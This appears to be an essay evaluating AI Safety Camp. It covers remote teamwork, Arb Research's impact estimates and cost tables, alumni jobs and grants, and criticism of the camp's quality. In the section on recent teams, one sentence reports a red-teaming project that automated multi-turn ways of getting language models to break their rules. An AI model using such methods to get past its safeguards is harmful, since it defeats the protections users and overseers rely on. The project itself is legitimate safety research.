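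The team's size may have helped here, because six projects could move forward separately. The members also had an expert to consult. Three people working on a single theory that only their lead fully understood would have been in more trouble. If a team loses its lead, a separate coordinator can at least keep the meetings going, but if the lead was also the coordinator, the team loses both. Neither the 2024 calls for participants nor the later template has a procedure for replacing a lead or settling a dispute, so a team would do well to name a deputy in its first week.

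The first camp could offer more help on the spot. On the fifth day it held a "team debugging" session for whatever was slowing teams down, followed by sessions where participants discussed their problems in pairs or small groups. Two experienced workshop mentors, Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann, were there to help with team problems. According to Linsefors and her fellow organisers, everyone got along so well that the two mentors had only a handful of private conversations, though some people were glad to have somebody to vent to. A few participants found the group sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research, so the organisers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening.

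Such sessions would be easy to hold on a video call, but it is harder to notice remotely that a team needs one, because a member who hasn't replied may have lost interest or may just be having a busy week.

### What is harder at a distance

Most of the participants Steiner interviewed for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* thought they would prefer working remotely, though they hadn't tried both. Steiner saw this as a strong argument for remote projects, given the lower costs, but acknowledged that it might apply mainly to machine learning. Programmers can divide up a task, work separately and check whether the code runs, while people still trying to define a concept first have to find out whether they mean the same thing by it.

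Ellen suggested in reply that groups may do conceptual research better with spontaneous chats and a flip chart at a retreat. Two comments in the 2018 feedback support this. One participant found it hard to do mathematics over the internet. Another said being in the same place had been vital for reaching a shared understanding, but not for the work itself, and expected programming projects to be different. These are only impressions, and Demski's team did make progress on theory online, though it took an unusual amount of the lead's time.

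The camp's length causes a separate problem. Steiner argued that a short, fixed period discourages conceptual work, which involves a lot of undirected trial and error, and favours projects that look more like engineering. In 2018, the founders had similarly predicted that teams would mostly extend existing research. A retreat of the same length wouldn't solve this, although it might help a team understand its own question sooner.

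The founders also planned to finish the projects in person, because finishing takes intensive communication. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a similar choice by a programme in Finland, which taught remotely and held its project week in person.

Remote teams also have less contact with each other. At the first camp, members of different teams met in small groups to help each other with their problems. One participant in the second camp realised only afterwards that they could have talked to other teams more, especially when tired, to get insight into their own work. Online, the opening weekend includes one-on-one chats, but after that someone usually has to arrange a conversation with another team. Many participants probably don't learn what the other teams were doing until the final presentations, when it is too late to use their advice.

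## What is known about the results

The most thorough attempt to measure what the camp achieves is *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), produced by the consultancy Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate the camp's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. They looked up the publication records of 101 participants in editions 4 to 6, and 24 alumni from all editions answered a survey.

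The camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for this investigation. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni, and AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. Leech stepped aside and gave the investigation to Sam Holton, who had no ties to the camp, though the directors and organisers could comment before publication. In a discussion under AI Safety Camp's 2024 appeal for funds, one commenter doubted that people are often willing to criticise a client in public. Remmelt Ellen accepted that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". However, the report sets out its steps, so readers can check them.

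### From 21 people to an estimate of 5 to 10 per cent

Holton counted new researchers because a field's output depends on how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a camp of a few months probably can't change the other three factors for long.

Of the 101 people, 21 (20.8 per cent) had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and anything that followed from it. Some of them already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Excluding them left eight people (7.9 per cent) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. From this, Holton estimated with 70 per cent confidence that the share in future editions would be 5 to 10 per cent. That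 range is narrow for such a small sample, because with eight people out of 101, chance alone gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent.

In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7 per cent) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment work. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Satisfied alumni may be more likely to answer, so Holton also calculated the share assuming the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, which gives four out of 249, or 1.6 per cent. The true share could be even lower if any of those four are wrong about the camp's effect on them, and nobody can observe the careers they would have had without it. Elsewhere, the report gives the number of pivotal cases as five and names Leech, Arb's own director, as a typical one.

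To estimate the cost, Holton assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of between $60,000 and $300,000. The figures in the table come from applying the same arithmetic to each percentage and rounding the results to the nearest $100.

| Basis | Share converted | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 | At $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
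| Survey respondents who called it pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Top of Holton's range | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Plausible change of course (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Bottom of Holton's range | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Survey floor (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,400 | $186,800 |

The organisers quote a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. These are Holton's two middle estimates, the lower for a cheap camp with a low conversion rate and the higher for an expensive camp with a high one. The full range on the same assumptions is $6,000 to $60,000. Two organisers' pay for the eleventh edition came to $61,000, so the assumption of a cheap camp is closer to what the camp has lately spent. None of these estimates includes unpaid work. A hundred people working the current 140 hours each put in 14,000 hours, which is 1,400 to 2,800 hours per new researcher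 at Holton's conversion rates.

Holton compared these costs with the Long-Term Future Fund's upskilling grants, which averaged $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheaper even if every such grant produced a new researcher. As Holton acknowledged, though, the people being compared are at different stages, and a grant also pays for a year of someone's time.

### What the numbers leave out

The assessment had no comparison group, and some of the eight would probably have reached the same outcome by studying alone. Project leads turned down 228 applicants for the tenth edition, and those who narrowly missed a place could be followed as a comparison group. They would differ a little from those who got in, but much less than the general public does.

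Holton did not try to measure whether participants got better at working with others. Nor did he try to measure the quality of their later research, so a workshop paper counts as much as an important discovery. The method can also miss successes. People who went into policy or advocacy may never have published, and people whose only papers continued their camp project aren't counted.

All three editions that Holton tracked also predate the change to lead-run projects. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Holton and Yagudin's report, thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one programme. Holton replied that the tracking covered only three online editions for this reason, and Leech added that the result probably doesn't generalise to other editions. Leech thought the camp had mainly encouraged him to see himself as someone who could do this work,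 and he expected this effect to be far stronger in person.

### Converting people or speeding them up

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to treating new researchers as the main measure of success. He wrote that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway but would have taken much longer to become competent. He wanted to judge both programmes by how efficiently they turn people who understand the problem into people who can do research and get hired. Holton agreed that the two programmes were complementary. Linda Linsefors rejected the idea that the camp is one stage of a pipeline, because participants arrive with very different amounts of experience and some come back. For example, one lead from the previous edition had just joined someone else's project as an ordinary member.

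JJ Hepburn, who took part in the third edition, wrote under AI Safety Camp's 2025 appeal that the camp had probably brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. If he would have entered the field eventually, a count of people the camp converted would leave him out. Suppose each of the four "pivotal" survey respondents gave the field ten extra years of work, and each of the eight who felt nudged gave it one. Conversion would then account for forty years and acceleration for eight, or twenty-four if each nudge was worth three years.

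How one values those years matters even more. In the same comments, Holton supposed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten years of work, which gives 333 researcher-years per million dollars. Joel Becker pointed out that Holton's comparison model discounts future work by 20 per cent a year and weights research engineers at a tenth of research scientists. Holton recalculated in less than a day, with no new information about the camp. Ten discounted years are worth about 4.5, and if half the alumni become scientists and the engineers count for nothing, the figure falls to about 75 per million dollars. A three-year delay before they start work would halve it again.

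Kidd also thought Arb had overlooked people who learn to lead research, whom he thought the field lacked most. This omission matters more now than in editions 4 to 6, because every current project has a lead. Holton had treated hard-to-model effects as negligible, but agreed that this one deserved a follow-up.

Arb was supposed to write a second report. Linsefors said Arb would interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and would ask people who had attended several programmes how to divide the credit. One commenter, for example, had gone from the camp to an introductory course, two rounds of MATS and then a grant for independent research. The second report doesn't seem to have appeared. Neither AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, from April 2024, nor the January 2025 appeal mentions it.

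### What participants report

After the first camp, Linsefors and her fellow organisers reported that at least two of the 21 participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and that another eight felt more motivated or confident about doing research. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before the camp.

All 21 people who filled in the feedback form for the second AI Safety Camp, held at Loutí near Prague in October 2018, rated the camp four or five out of five, with an average of 4.76. They gave one of the lowest ratings, 3.19, to the way the camp then generated research topics. The form asked mostly about satisfaction, but a few people described something they had learned or done. One learned to use a Python debugger, another gained confidence by fixing a small program, and a third was proudest of proving a theorem. Participants rated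 their teams 4.43 on average. One who really liked their team added that "we did not criticize each other's work enough", so a high team rating doesn't necessarily mean that members corrected each other's mistakes.

Arb came closer to asking about skill in its survey, where 23 alumni rated, from one to five, how valuable the camp had been for "developing research relevant skills and understanding AI safety". But the question combines skills with understanding, and people are poor judges of their own progress in a field they have just entered. About 30 per cent said the camp had greatly helped their career. Fourteen of 20 had mentioned their camp work in later applications, and two of those thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job.

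Chris Leong, who had led a project on wise AI advisers, wrote in a testimony under the 2025 appeal that the weekly meetings made him do work he would otherwise have put off until the next day. His team also found reading he would have missed and suggested ideas he would never have considered. Tristan Williams, another lead, reported in his testimony that two team members had gone on to focus on AI safety, and that at least one of them gave the project much of the credit. He added that he had no idea what the counterfactual effect was.

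### Jobs, grants and AI Standards Lab

For that appeal, AI Safety Camp counted 43 jobs in AI safety, ten organisations founded by alumni and $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. The itemised list has 29 jobs and at least 16 founders, so the 43 presumably includes most of the founders. The organisers counted only the cases they knew about. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus of the sixth edition, noticed that his team's grant was missing from an earlier AI Safety Camp funding page. The itemised list also includes a job at OpenAI, although the organisers say they consider such positions harmful on balance. Arb, by contrast, assumed that more AI safety research is good wherever it is done.

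Eleven projects received grants totaling $1.378 million, with a median of $30,000. Two projects received almost two-thirds of the money. An eighth-edition project called Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI received $594,000. The other received $305,000 for work on the argument that advanced AI can't be kept safe, which is Ellen's own line of research.

That second project is probably the origin of AI Standards Lab, which works on technical standards companies can use to comply with the European Union's AI Act. At least two alumni founded the Lab and another took a job there. Ariel Gil joined the eighth edition in 2023 and was still working on the standards in January 2025. He guessed that without the camp he would have found a full-time job in the field at least a year later, and that the EU standards then nearing completion would have been "a lot weaker". The grants came from several funders,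 including $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from Open Philanthropy.

Gil thinks volunteers are well placed to start projects like this one, which might not persuade a funder at first but can raise money more easily once they have some results. He expects other projects to fail. His account of how a volunteer project can go on to win funding is believable, and the later grants show that outside funders thought the work was worth funding. But the effect on the EU standards is his own estimate, and AI Standards Lab is the camp's best-known success rather than a typical team.

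In a ninth-edition project on the same law, Marcel Mir, a recent law graduate, helped a team design a way for AI developers to disclose copyrighted training data. The team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the EU's AI Office and received a $10,000 grant. Mir was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels.

### What recent teams have produced

In September 2025, AI Safety Camp published the teams' own summaries of the tenth edition. Several teams reported definite findings. One measured whether language models revise their beliefs consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, and found that larger and more capable models did this better. Another automated several ways of getting a model to break its rules over the course of a conversation, and found them more effective than single requests, even against the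 best models at the time. A third submitted a paper to AAAI, a large AI conference, on how heavily some models rely on punctuation when processing text.

Other results were tentative. A team comparing brain recordings with the internal activity of GPT-2, an old language model, found small correlations and said more experiments were needed. Another team tested what sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into understandable parts, fail to capture. One of its experiments was inconclusive, and the team got stuck training the tool it needed for another. A team trying to build an "ideally virtuous" AI had run a survey and generated more than 1,000 moral dilemmas, but had not yet trained a model. Members of an advocacy project handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people, but they didn't report in their summary whether anyone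 changed their mind.

This is a respectable amount of work for part-time volunteers, but submissions and summaries are weak evidence of quality. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp published descriptions of the projects, but no comparable summary of their results seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### The dispute over the camp's quality

When AI Safety Camp ran out of money in January 2024, Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, commented on its funding appeal to ask whether funders had a good reason not to support it. Kwa had heard that the camp used to be good but saw little evidence that it still was. Of the papers the organisers listed, only two dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. The latest edition at the time had 52 participants.

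Bushnaq replied that the list contained only eight papers since 2018, so two recent ones were little evidence of a decline. Linsefors, who expects more from what people learn than from the projects' direct output, pointed out that alumni had since published a great deal. Kwa reasonably argued for counting that later research, because a few people usually produce most of a field's important work. Linsefors agreed that this would be a better measure than the projects' own papers, but was unsure how much the most successful alumni would have achieved without the camp.

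Kwa also examined the eighth edition's post on soft optimisation and judged it slightly worse than one of Kwa's own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks. Kwa estimated that the team's post had taken 24. A team member put it at 12 to 15, and said the team were beginners working about ten hours a week, and that much of that time went on learning the subject. By either estimate, the team was slower than one more practised researcher. That is a fair criticism of the camp as a way to produce research, but a much weaker one if the camp's purpose is training.

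The most personal criticism concerned Ellen. He believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) safe, and he had been sharing essays by Forrest Landry that argue this. Kwa thought the essays were almost certainly "crankery" and worried that Ellen couldn't tell good research from bad. Ellen conceded that he should not have shared some of them before they were polished, but thought critics were dismissing the argument without studying it. In the tenth edition he led a team that tried to express part of the argument mathematically, and the team called its work a first, exploratory step.

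Bushnaq was also unimpressed by the essays, but said Ellen had been posting such things during the sixth edition and that camp was still excellent. Linsefors said she and Ellen accepted projects separately, and that she had accepted most of them. Her answer was a good one in 2024, when about one project in six aimed to stop or pause AI. It is weaker now that Linsefors has left and Ellen's share of the projects has grown to about a third, although Robert Kralisch selects the research projects.

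Oliver Habryka objected to the projects and their leads. He had been happy with the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier grants to the camp, but he expected much less from editions after 2021 and so gave little weight to its past record. Arb's figures can't be used to answer him, because the last edition Holton tracked was in 2022. Linsefors replied a year later that this was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. She wrote that the camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, and that different critics would consider different projects bad.

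Leong was grateful to the camp but wanted it to filter projects more strictly, because newcomers cannot yet judge which directions are promising. Linsefors replied that the camp already checked every project's theory of change, and argued that even a mediocre project would teach many people more than they would learn on their own. If she is right, weak projects do less damage than the critics fear, but nobody has compared people who joined mediocre projects with people who worked on their own.

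The camp's reputation recovered somewhat that November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants and then recommended charities in *The Big Nonprofits Post*. He put the camp first among programmes that bring new people into AI safety and called it "the gold standard for this type of thing", but he prefaced this with "by all accounts" and said he would start there if he were going to back such a programme at all. Austin Chen, who made a small donation in the next fundraiser, wrote that he had no inside knowledge of the camp and was mostly deferring to what he had read online.
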